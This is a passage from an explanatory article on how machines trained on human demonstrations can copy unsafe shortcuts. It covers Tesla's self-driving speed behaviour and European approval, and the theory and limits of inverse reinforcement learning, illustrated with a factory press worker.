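De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train the policy so that it can rely on different subsets of its inputs, and then find out which subset is right. Engineers can do that by asking an expert about selected situations, or by running the alternatives and comparing their scores. At the press, the result of the second method depends on how the versions are scored. If they are scored on finished parts, the version that ignores the blank will probably win, for the same reason that robots can pass standard benchmarks while behaving unsafely.

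### A rolling stop that Tesla programmed

Driving provides the best-documented case of a machine in public use that learned from imperfect people. Most of these people are car owners, not workers, but they too routinely break rules for their own reasons. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and changes lanes while a human driver watches the road and remains responsible.

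Tesla's engineers programmed some cars to roll slowly through stop signs, and the cars did so for more than a year. The habit looks very much like one copied from human drivers, who often do the same. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a software release in October 2020 introduced a "rolling stop" function that let the car pass through an all-way-stop junction at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). The driver had to have enabled the function, and every road at the junction had to have a limit of 30 mph or less. The car also had to have a clear enough view and detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

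Tesla met the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, twice in January 2022 to discuss the function, and then recalled 53,822 vehicles to disable it. The company knew of no collisions or injuries caused by the function.

Tesla's rolling stop was a shortcut with explicit conditions, which NHTSA could discuss with Tesla, and Tesla could remove the function with one software update. A rolling stop that a network had learned from drivers might look identical to a bystander, but it would have no list of conditions. The network might have learned to roll slowly through the stop without learning to check for cyclists, and removing the habit would mean retraining the network or adding a rule to override it.

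### Learning from drivers who speed

From 2023, Tesla described a different method, in which a neural network learns to drive from clips of human driving that people have graded for quality. *Article 39*, Tesla's safety case for European regulators, says the network learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". Trained operators have also driven about 2 million miles by hand in Europe to produce what Tesla calls "Golden Manual" data.

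What the robot learns at the press depends on how graders select good demonstrations. If they discard every cycle with the gate open, the robot learns to close it. If they check only whether the part is sound, open-gate cycles remain in the training data and the robot can still learn to leave the gate open. Someone grading driving clips could likewise reward a smooth, confident driver who is 10 km/h over the limit, particularly if every other car in the clip is going just as fast.

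Reuters interviewed nine former Tesla data labellers, who marked good and bad driving in video from customers' cars, and a former self-driving engineer. Five of the former employees said that clips of FSD regularly showed speeding, and that engineers and others above them treated it as a low priority. One had seen a car doing 60 mph in a 25 mph zone. Reuters did not see the clips. The speeding may not all come from imitation, since one labeller linked cars going 20 to 30 mph over the limit to the introduction of "Mad Max", a mode for more aggressive driving.

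Tesla's own tests on fixed routes in six European cities offer another hint. A test counted as a failure if the safety driver had to take over for safety or to prevent a traffic violation. Tesla recorded no safety-critical events in any of the tests. Out of 24 kinds of situation, FSD did worst at keeping out of bus lanes, with a pass rate of 92.85%, and second worst at stop signs (92.94%). It passed 99.66% of tests at pedestrian crossings and all 1,181 in which it had to give way to trams. People often bend the rules on bus lanes and stop signs, so copied habits would produce roughly this pattern. But FSD did third worst at motorway exits, which drivers don't habitually miss, so these situations may just be harder.

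### Tesla's case for keeping up with traffic

In 2026 Tesla made five requests to European regulators, one of which was to let FSD raise its maximum speed to suit the surrounding traffic, even above the speed limit it had detected. Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law lets authorities approve new technology that conflicts with existing technical rules if the manufacturer shows that it is at least as safe. The Finnish transport agency Traficom lists this kind of contextual speed setting among the ways the system departs from current legislation.

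FSD also has a "speed offset" feature, which is certainly deliberate and lets the driver choose a margin above the speed limit. In a 2023 US recall notice, Tesla told owners that it was removing the fixed offset option but keeping the percentage one.

Tesla has a reasonable argument for matching traffic. Cars sometimes get the speed limit wrong, and the company says its function reduces the risk of driving much more slowly than everyone else as a result. For example, a car on a motorway might read a 50 km/h sign meant for an exit lane and slow down in front of traffic doing 120. A human driver would notice the mistake from the speed of the other cars, but a strict cap at the detected limit would prevent the car from correcting it that way.

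As evidence, Tesla took 708 random samples from the driving of its European engineering fleet and excluded those at very low speeds, leaving 680. The car was going no faster than the median speed of surrounding traffic in 668 of these, and it was not going faster than the fastest nearby vehicle in any of them.

These samples are weak evidence of how often FSD speeds, because Tesla included a sample only if the car was already above the limit that its system had determined. A single vehicle, ahead or behind, could also count as the surrounding traffic, so a driver stuck behind the Tesla at the same speed would count as evidence that the Tesla was keeping up with traffic.

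A function that had copied a routine violation would also match the traffic. The press worker would pass the same test in a workshop where everybody left the gate open. To show that the function mostly corrects wrong limits, somebody would have to compare the detected limit with the roadside sign in each sample and count how often the detected limit was wrong.

Tesla's collision figures deserve some weight. In North America, Teslas using FSD had a major collision rate 40% to 69% lower than manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. This comparison avoids one flaw that Reuters found in Tesla's public claims, which compared cars averaging 4.1 years old with an American fleet averaging 12.8. But Tesla acknowledges that it couldn't control directly for traffic density, weather or time of day, and drivers may switch FSD off when the road gets difficult.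 Even if FSD is safer overall, the speeding may make it less safe than it could be.

### Three explanations for 44 km/h

Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, tested Tesla's FSD over three days and about 400 km in July 2026. The car exceeded the limit on most of the 30 km/h stretches the group tested around Brussels, averaging 44 km/h, according to *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. The screen showed that the car had recognised the 30 km/h signs but often displayed a limit of 50 km/h anyway.

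An average of 44 km/h fits three explanations about equally well. If the software was using a limit of 50, the car was driving below that limit. If the driver had set the largest offset available at the time, 50%, the ceiling in a 30 zone would have been 45. And an ordinary driver could plausibly drive at 44 on a street that looks like it should have a limit of 50, so a network trained on ordinary drivers might well do the same.

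The wrong limit is the best supported of the three explanations for the Brussels result, because the testers could see it on the screen. The car had recognised the sign but still displayed a different limit, so the mistake came after it read the sign. The software may have given more weight to an outdated map or the look of the road than to the sign. The speed functions show that Tesla was willing to let the car exceed a limit even when it had the right one, but they don't explain why the display showed the wrong number.

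The evidence that Tesla's cars learned to speed by copying people is more circumstantial. Tesla trains on human driving, people speed, and the former labellers remember that managers didn't much mind speeding. To rule out other causes, a tester would need a car that exceeded the limit while displaying it correctly and with every speed function switched off.

The group's videos of cyclists may be better evidence of imitation. They show the car attempting to overtake on streets where the law forbids it, which no speed setting explains. Either the car misidentified the type of street or it had learned from drivers who overtake on such streets. The group also found FSD cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists, often giving way before it had to. If the network learned the overtaking from people, it probably learned the courtesy from them too.

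The campaign group's test was small, with only three days of driving, and Tesla did not answer Reuters' questions about it. The Flemish transport ministry, which had approved FSD for Belgium, replied that FSD is a learning system and that the driver "remains 100% responsible". That answer is less useful for a robot at a factory press, because a factory would usually buy the robot so that nobody has to stand beside it, ready to close the gate.

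### The Dutch cap and the European vote

In April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, became the first EU regulator to approve FSD. RDW says in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that it tested the system for more than 18 months and judged it at least as safe as other driver-assistance systems, because the car monitors the driver continuously and strictly. RDW also stressed that a car with FSD is not self-driving and that the driver must stay in control.

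In November, RDW announced that it had "assessed and approved changes" to the system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. Tesla requested the changes, according to Afonso (2026) in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, and the main one cut the maximum margin above the speed limit from 50% to 10%. The driver's chosen margin now resets to zero each time the car starts, and the other speed functions are off by default, according to IT之家's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026). San Vicente (2026), in *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD*, adds that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel above 130 km/h.

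The timing probably had more to do with politics than with any new safety finding. Germany had said it would vote for EU-wide approval if Tesla renamed the system and capped the margin at 10%, and the November changes did both. RDW judged that the changes would not harm how the system works and saw no need to amend its original approval.

Tesla had told regulators that its network's driving comes from a continuous optimisation and doesn't fit traditional rule-based regulation. The new cap suggests that a fixed rule can coexist with a learned policy, at least for speed. Speed is an easy case, because the car can measure it directly and the limit is a single number. An interlock that stops a press from running while its gate is open is about as simple. A rule such as "look for cyclists first" is much harder to add afterwards.

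The cap also helps only when the software has the right speed limit. In a 30 km/h zone that it recognises correctly, the driver's margin now allows 33 km/h instead of 45. If the software takes the limit to be 50, the same 10% margin allows 55, and the car could still average 44 without using any of it. Repeating the Belgian test with the new software and its default settings would help show why the car was speeding. If the average fell to about 30, the old speed settings were probably the cause. If it stayed near 44 while the screen showed 50, the wrong limit would be the more likely cause. If it stayed there while the screen showed 30, copied habit would be the most likely explanation.

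Ten EU countries had approved the system by early November. EU-wide approval requires at least 15 countries with at least 65% of the population, and Italy and Germany have both said they support it. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) opposes both functions that let the car exceed the speed limit. It called on the EU to reject them in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), published before the November cut.

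RDW receives monthly reports on Tesla's assisted driving system and says that no relevant incident has required it to intervene since April, according to TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026). This is mildly reassuring about crashes but not about speeding, because a car doing 44 in a 30 zone usually doesn't crash. The EU's technical committee discusses the matter in confidence, and its members may vote on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

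## Inferring a worker's aims from behaviour, and where the inference fails

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) could keep a robot from leaving the gate open as the press worker does, but only if engineers can work out what the worker wanted. That is hard because pay, beliefs and planning also shape the worker's behaviour.

### From actions to a reward function

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the problem its standard form. The learner has to find the worker's aim, expressed as a reward function *R*, which here gives a number to each state. It knows the possible states, such as "blank seated, gate open", and the actions possible in each. It also knows the probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′, and the discount factor *γ*, a number just below 1 that multiplies a reward for each step of delay. Finally,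 it knows the worker's policy *π* and assumes that this policy is the best possible one for the worker's aim.

For any guess at *R*, the learner can calculate how good each state is for somebody who follows the worker's policy:

*V*(*s*) = *R*(*s*) + *γ* Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *π*(*s*)) *V*(*s*′)

The sum runs over all the states that could come next. Now suppose the worker does something different, *a*, just once and then goes back to normal. That is worth

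*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*) + *γ* Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′)

If the policy really is the best possible, no one-off change can improve on it, so *Q*(*s*, *π*(*s*)) must be at least as large as *Q*(*s*, *a*) for every state and action. *R*(*s*) appears on both sides and drops out, as Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of university lecture slides, shows step by step. What remains is

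Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *π*(*s*)) *V*(*s*′) ≥ Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′)

For a worker who always left the gate open, this means that what follows an open gate must be at least as good, on average, as what follows a closed one. Because *V* is linear in *R*, a computer can use standard methods to search for rewards that satisfy all the inequalities.

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

The search always succeeds, because a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour equally good and so satisfies every inequality. In the Indian Institute of Science's *Lecture 23 Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, students have to spot an obvious solution of this kind before they learn the usual remedy, which is to add a second criterion. Ng and Russell chose the reward under which the worker's policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. That produces a single answer, but the margin is a mathematical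 convenience, not evidence about the worker.

Even among rewards that favour some actions over others, many lead to the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when a combination of three changes turns one into the other.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change what the worker should do. Neither does potential shaping, which adds points and later subtracts them. For example, a reward function could give the worker five points for picking up a metal blank and subtract five for letting go of it, with a small correction for discounting. The worker would seem to like holding metal, even though the best actions would be the same as before.

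The remaining change moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average, and it matters more for safety. Suppose a stroke with the gate open injures the worker once in 100,000 times. One reward function subtracts 1 point for every open stroke. Another subtracts 100,000 points for an injury and nothing otherwise. Both subtract an average of 1 point per open stroke, so they lead to the same behaviour at this press. At a press where injuries are twice as likely, the second function subtracts an average of 2 points per open stroke, while the first still subtracts 1. Footage from the original press can't show which function a robot should use at the new press.

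Recording the same worker at two different presses might make the worker's aims less ambiguous. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Cao and colleagues with showing in 2021 that combining data from several environments reduces this ambiguity. A buyer of footage from one factory usually doesn't have that option.

### Allowing for inconsistent workers

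The assumption that the worker always chooses the best action fails at the press for a simpler reason. The worker leaves the gate open in 80 cycles and closes it in 20. If the cycles are alike, a learner that makes this assumption must conclude that the two actions are equally good. It would conclude the same from a split of 50 to 50 or 99 to 1, so it ignores the ratio, which is the most informative number in the recording.

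Most IRL methods therefore assume that people choose better actions more often, but not always. In the Boltzmann model, the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value:

*P*(*a* | *s*) ∝ exp(*β* · *Q*(*s*, *a*))

Here *Q* is the value of taking the action and then behaving as well as possible, and *β* describes how consistent the person is. At *β* = 0 the person chooses at random, and as *β* grows the person comes closer to always choosing the best action. With only two actions, the formula becomes

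log(*P*(open) / *P*(closed)) = *β* · (*Q*(open) − *Q*(closed))

The left-hand side is the log-odds of leaving the gate open. It is zero for a 50% rate, positive above that and negative below.

Economists have used the same formula, which they call the logit model, for decades to study how people choose. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) compare the two fields and point out that economists can interpret the formula differently. They can assume that each person makes the best choice given everything they know, rather than choosing erratically, and that the choice looks random only because the observer knows less. On that view, there may have been good reasons for all 20 closed gates that the camera did not record.

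The approach works on a large scale for predicting what people prefer. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published application, in which Google Maps researchers inferred a route preference function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. But drivers mostly bear the consequences of their route choices themselves, and nobody pays them to choose a particular route.

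### What an open gate seems to be worth

Suppose the choice in one cycle has no effect on later cycles, so the difference in *Q* is a difference in reward. The log-odds are log(80/20) = 1.39. Setting *β* to 1 fixes the unit of value, so an advantage of one unit makes an action 2.72 times as likely as the alternative. A learner that ignores the bonus will infer that the worker values an open gate in itself, at +1.39.

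A robot that maximises this reward leaves the gate open every time. A direct copy that picks actions in proportion to their probabilities would do better, because it would close the gate in 20% of cycles. The Boltzmann model treats those 20 closed gates as lapses, which a robot that plans well doesn't reproduce. More footage of the same worker would only make the estimate of 1.39 more precise.

Now suppose the three seconds saved are worth 2 units to the worker in bonus pay. The 1.39 is then the sum of the bonus and *w*, which is whatever an open gate is worth to the worker apart from pay:

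*w* + 2 = 1.39, so *w* = −0.61

The worker actually dislikes leaving the gate open. Without the bonus, the log-odds of leaving it open would be −0.61, and the worker would do so in 1/(1 + e^0.61) = 35% of cycles. A robot given this aim and no bonus closes the gate every time. The same recording and formula can therefore produce robots that behave in opposite ways, depending on whether the worker was paid a bonus.

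### Comparing shifts with and without the bonus

This calculation assumed *β* = 1. Theorists often treat a wrong *β* as harmless, since the Boltzmann formula depends only on the product of *β* and the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about a closely related model, showing that if the learner misjudges how random the person's choices are, the inferred reward is the true one multiplied by a constant. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant doesn't change which action is best.

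But at the press, the learner subtracts a bonus of known size from the total. If the total is on the wrong scale, what remains can have the wrong sign:

| *β* | Total value of an open gate | Value apart from the bonus (*w*) | Open-gate rate without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.77 | +0.77 | 60% |
| 1 | 1.39 | −0.61 | 35% |
| 2 | 0.69 | −1.31 | 7% |

Every row fits the original recording perfectly. In the top row the worker likes an open gate, and in the other two the worker dislikes it. The rows disagree about what the worker would do without the bonus, and a factory can find that out by paying the same worker a flat hourly wage for a shift and recording it. The two shifts give two equations:

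log-odds with the bonus = *β*(*w* + 2)

log-odds without the bonus = *βw*

Subtracting the second from the first leaves 2*β*. If the worker leaves the gate open in 35 of 100 cycles on the flat wage, the log-odds are −0.62, so *β* = (1.39 + 0.62)/2 = 1.00 and *w* = −0.62, which matches the earlier −0.61 apart from rounding. With 100 cycles of each kind, the standard error is about 0.16 for both *β* and *w*, so even a short recording can show that the worker dislikes the open gate. A factory that never pays flat wages could compare two sizes of bonus instead.

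Economists estimate preferences for much the same reason, to predict what people will do under incentives that nobody has tried. In an example from Rawat and Rust, Denmark had always taxed new cars heavily, so economists had little data on the effects of lower taxes. They estimated Danish car owners' preferences under the high tax, then used them to calculate how the owners would behave under lower ones.

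The comparison assumes the bonus is the only difference between the shifts. If a supervisor watches the flat-wage shift more closely, some of the extra closed gates will be due to that supervision. If the worker closed the gate in those 20 cycles to keep output down and protect the bonus rate, as Roy's colleagues held back their output, then the flat wage also removes a reason to close it. The change in how often the worker closes the gate would then mix two effects, and the formula would assign both to the bonus.

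### The worker's own price on danger

Even if everything goes right, this worker values leaving the gate open at −0.61, a loss about 31% as large as the value of the bonus. If the three seconds saved earned the worker three cents, the worker would be treating an open stroke as a loss of about 0.9 cents.

The figure of −0.61 also combines danger with effort, because leaving the gate open saves the worker a tedious movement. If avoiding that movement is worth 0.5, the worker must put the danger at 1.11 to reach that total. The tedium doesn't affect a robot, so it should use 1.11. Separating danger from effort would take another comparison, such as a shift with a powered gate that takes just as long but needs no effort.

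Most of the 1.11 also reflects the worker's concern for their own hand, which is no longer in the press when the robot does the job. The worker may have considered the technician who clears jams, but the recording doesn't show how much.

A large enough reward can also outweigh the value placed on a safety rule. The deployer will want the robot to work quickly, so engineers will probably add a reward for output. If that reward makes three seconds worth more than 0.61, the deployer will have recreated the bonus, and a robot with the worker's aim will leave the gate open in every cycle. This is one reason to treat some safety rules as constraints, which no amount of output can outweigh, although inferring constraints from people who break them has problems of its own.

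### When the model leaves out what the worker knew

A learner can miss relevant information other than the bonus. A worker who closes the gate for exactly the 20 blanks that feel crooked is perfectly consistent, but a learner that can't tell the blanks apart infers that the worker is inconsistent and mildly prefers open gates. The resulting robot leaves the gate open for every crooked blank.

Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) warn in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that information missing from a dataset can make good decisions look poor, for example in healthcare, and that standard IRL may then infer a misleading reward. Their method looks for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the person's actions optimal. At the press, that would mean asking how different the 20 blanks would have to be for closing the gate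 to make sense. If a small difference is enough, it may be worth sending somebody to inspect the blanks. The result is only a hint, though, because the blanks may not actually differ in that way.

Limited attention can cause similar confusion. A worker who no longer notices the gate behaves much like one who wants it open. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) compares these two kinds of explanation, inattention and preference, in a driving task with cones, parked cars and patches of ice. The paper fits a standard IRL model, which assumes unlimited attention, to drivers whose attention was limited, and lets the model add an imaginary reward for driving over ice. Such a reward can make up for the missing attention in the model's predictions, but a robot that adopted it as a goal would seek out ice.

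*More Than Irrational* (2025) proposes a model in which imperfect memory causes behaviour that looks irrational. The model assumes that the person and the learner both know how the environment works, and the researchers think its account of memory is probably too simple for realistically sophisticated people.

People also change during a recording. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on uncertain or suboptimal people assumed that their policies stayed fixed. A new worker might leave the gate open in 65% of the first 50 cycles and, after watching the colleague at the next press, in 95% of the last 50. A learner that assumes a fixed policy would infer log-odds of 1.39 from the 80% average, although the actual log-odds were 0.62 in the first half and 2.94 in the second.

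### A perverse worker who fits the recording

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a learner can't work out both a person's aims and their mistakes from data alone, even if it knows exactly what the person would do in every state.

We can describe a person by a pair (*p*, *R*), where *R* is the reward function and the planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy. The planner therefore contains all the person's skill, biases and errors. A pair fits the observed policy *π* if *p*(*R*) = *π*. Every reward function is part of some pair that fits, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always returns *π*.

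Some of these pairs are absurd. In one, the worker wants nothing and leaves the gate open by pure reflex. In another, the worker's only aim is to perform exactly the movements in the recording. The most troubling pair reverses everything. Define the planner −*p* so that, given any reward function, it does what *p* would do with the opposite one: −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(−(−*R*)) = *p*(*R*) = *π*

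At the press, *p* might be a sensible planner and *R* a wish for money and intact fingers. The reversed pair describes a worker who wants to be poor and injured but plans so badly that they always do the opposite of what would achieve this. Both pairs predict every movement equally well, but a robot that planned competently for the aims in the second pair would be extremely dangerous.

When explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The reversed pair needs only two extra minus signs, so it is almost exactly as simple as the original. The absurd pairs are even simpler. In any pair that fits, running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy, and the absurd pairs add only a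 line or two of code to it. A realistic description of a person needs far more code, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it appears.

The simplicity argument is not a complete proof. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't happen in reasonable languages. They conjecture that realistic pairs are complex, citing examples such as an irrelevant number, which can shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

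They also show that without assumptions about the planner, a robot can't even limit how badly it might do. Whatever it does, some reward function that fits the behaviour would put its score at least half as far below the best achievable score as the worst possible robot's. They conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Humans judge each other's aims all the time, often in similar ways, so they must share assumptions like these.

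The perverse press worker is hard to believe in, and assuming that people mostly try to get what they want rules them out. Milder cases are harder. Suppose one worker understands the danger and puts it at 0.61 units per stroke. Another would put it at 1.22 if they knew the true injury rate, but believes injuries are half as likely as they are. Ignoring effort, the two behave identically, with and without the bonus. Now suppose the deployer adds an output reward that makes three seconds worth 1 unit. A robot with the true injury rate and the first worker's aim leaves the gate open, while one with the second worker's aim closes it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies this side of the problem and assumes that behaviour only partly reveals an agent's beliefs about the world and its reward. To learn what the press worker believes, we could simply ask how often they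 think people get hurt.

### Learning people's biases from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) had a neural network learn the demonstrators' planner instead of assuming one. The demonstrators were simulated, so the researchers knew their true rewards. Each moved around a 14-by-14 grid with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. There were twelve kinds of demonstrator: an ideal one, five with biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and a noisy version of each. The researchers scored each inferred reward by how much true reward someone would collect by planning perfectly with it, as a percentage of the maximum.

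| What the learner assumed | Average over the twelve demonstrators |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| The demonstrator follows the Boltzmann model | 79.7% |
| Nothing at first; it learned the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| The demonstrator is close to optimal; it then adjusted the planner | 86.4% |
| Nothing, and it had no tasks with known rewards | 2.6% |

The last row matches what Armstrong and Mindermann would predict. Starting from an assumption of near-optimality raised the score from 2.6% to 86.4%, so a weak assumption can improve the result a great deal.

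Shah and colleagues were still fairly pessimistic, because they judged that the network's imprecise planning lost more reward than learning biases gained. For the ideal demonstrator, an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward and the networks about 87%. But this comparison overstates the exact planner's advantage, since it averaged only 71.9% over all twelve demonstrators and recovered just 8.7% for one noisy demonstrator. A real worker is presumably closer to the noisy demonstrators than to the ideal one.

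The best method needed 7,000 example tasks with known rewards, which no factory has for its workers. But comparing bonus shifts with flat-wage shifts uses the same idea on a small scale. The factory sets the bonus, so it knows that part of the worker's reward, and the worker's response to it shows how consistently they pursue what they want.

### Which wrong models still give the right aim

Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns a learner that assumes almost nothing, whereas practical methods assume a particular model of behaviour, which is always somewhat wrong. Skalse and Abate (2023) work out which errors each standard model is robust to. They cover optimality, the Boltzmann model and maximal causal entropy, in which the person seeks reward but also places some weight *α* on keeping their behaviour varied.

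| Behaviour model | Errors that still leave the best policy correct | Errors that still leave the ranking of all policies correct |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | Not recoverable even without errors |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the person still takes the best action most often | A wrong *β* only |
| Maximal causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong *α* only |

The condition for the Boltzmann model is fairly loose. People can be careless in complicated ways, provided that their most common action is the right one for their aims. The press worker on a bonus fails this condition, because the worker usually leaves the gate open even though their aims, apart from the bonus, favour keeping it closed. So does anyone who routinely breaks a rule against their own better judgement. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) make the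 related criticism that methods of this type tend to assign high reward to frequent actions, whether or not they are good. They propose an alternative for groups of demonstrators of differing quality.

Under every standard model of behaviour, a learner can misjudge a worker's aims if it assumes the wrong discount factor or the wrong probabilities for what happens next. Suppose that working with the gate open lets in dust, which jams the press 100 cycles later. A worker who discounts by 2% per cycle gives that jam 13% of its full weight, while one who discounts by 1% gives it 37%. A learner that assumes 1% when the truth is 2% will infer that the worker minds jams only about a third as much as the worker does.

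Those theorems concern whether the inferred reward is exactly right, but a nearly right reward might be good enough. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore measures the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies identically. If the discount factor or the probabilities are even slightly wrong, the standard models can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, at which two reward functions are almost unrelated. For any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward, including the Boltzmann model, arbitrarily small changes in the observed policy can also cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

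The press shows why. A worker who leaves the gate open in 51% of cycles has log-odds of +0.04, and one who leaves it open in 49% has log-odds of −0.04. An observer could not tell these workers apart from a recording of ordinary length, but a robot that maximises the reward inferred from the first worker never closes the gate, and one that maximises the reward inferred from the second always does.

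### The case that small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also found that a tiny error in the behaviour model can, in the worst case, produce a huge error in the reward, but their example requires a person who deviates from the model at exactly the recorded actions. They proved that under a condition called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the error in the behaviour model. Roughly, the condition means that raising the reward for an action never makes a person less inclined to take it.

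They tested this on three grid worlds and on Lunar Lander, a simple game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The tests included simulated players who underestimated chance events, were short-sighted or were still learning. They also recorded ten real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer where the pad was. Its error shrank steadily, with no sudden failures, as its model of the players moved from near-perfect play towards the ten people's actual play.

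Skalse and Abate (2024) object that Hong and colleagues assumed a single best-fitting reward, which most real problems don't have, and didn't make clear how often log-concavity holds. They also object to measuring error by the squared distance between rewards, since two rewards can be close by that measure and still lead to opposite behaviour.

Both sides are right about the press. The only unknown there is *w*, much as the only unknown in Lunar Lander was the position of the pad, and the error in *w* is proportional to the error in the robot's estimate of the bonus. The true bonus is 2, which gives *w* = −0.61. A robot that puts the bonus at 1.5 gets −0.11, and one that puts it at 1 gets +0.39. But the first robot always closes the gate and the second never does. A bound on the error in the reward is therefore reassuring only if the true value of *w* is far enough from zero, and nobody knows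 that in advance.

### Why a wavering worker reveals more

An irrational worker can be easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality in small random worlds, where the learner had to identify the true reward among 64 candidates. When the learner knew exactly how the person was irrational and saw enough behaviour, seven of the eight kinds could make the reward easier to identify than perfect rationality did.

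Rational people with different aims often do the same thing. In a simulated driving task, a learner watched a driver merge into traffic and had to work out which of four rewards the driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their reward, so the learner did no better than guessing. It was easier to identify the rewards of drivers who planned only three steps ahead, because those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake.

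Likewise, a perfectly consistent press worker who closed the gate in all 100 cycles, despite a bonus worth 2 for leaving it open, would reveal only that avoiding an open gate is worth more than 2 to them. That value could be 2.1 or 200. If the worker sometimes left the gate open, how often they did so would help us estimate the value. The guarantees in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also exclude people who always choose the best action, because randomness in their choices is what makes the reward identifiable.

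This benefit depends on how the learner models people's biases. When Chan and colleagues' learner treated biased people as merely noisy, the standard assumption, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. In many cases, though, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one using the standard assumption. These results all come from simulations, since the researchers couldn't have checked the true aims of real people.

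Chan and colleagues suggest that people could be trained to act irrationally, for example short-sightedly, when they demonstrate tasks to robots. That might be reasonable in a driving simulator, but at a real press it would mean asking workers to take more risks with their hands. Disabling the press first would make the exercise safe, but then the workers would have no danger to weigh.

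## Methods for learning from demonstrators of mixed quality

With footage of a whole workforce rather than one worker, a learner can compare workers of different skill, and successful attempts with failed ones. It may be able to infer from these differences what everybody was trying to do. Several families of methods use this idea, and some have produced policies that outperform every demonstration they learned from.

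The press is a hard case for these methods if most of its workers leave the guard gate open to earn the bonus. None of the methods takes the workers' pay as an input, so they can detect the shortcut only if workers differ in how often they take it or if someone identifies it.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Think of each worker's behaviour as the right behaviour plus two errors, an error *b* that everyone shares and an error *e*ᵢ that belongs to worker *i* alone. The average of *n* workers is then wrong by

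*b* + (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ) / *n*

If the errors are independent and have no preferred direction, the second term shrinks with the square root of *n*. If 100 workers each misplace a blank by about 2 mm at random, a learner that averages their placements is off by only about 0.2 mm. But if a worn guide makes everybody place the blank 3 mm too far left, the average is also 3 mm too far left.

For a choice like closing the gate, a majority vote replaces the average. Suppose 25 workers each independently forget to close the gate in 30% of cycles. The majority still closes it in 98% of cycles. If a bonus instead leads each worker to leave it open in 80% of cycles, the majority closes it in only 0.04% of cycles, and recording more workers makes the majority even more likely to wrongly leave it open.

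Direct copying benefits a little when demonstrators' mistakes cancel out. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) note in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* that a cloned policy usually does about as well as the average demonstrator, and at best slightly better if the demonstrator's mistakes are roughly random. Shortcuts at work are rarely random, because colleagues teach them to each other and the same pay scheme rewards everyone for taking them.

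### Learning from rankings

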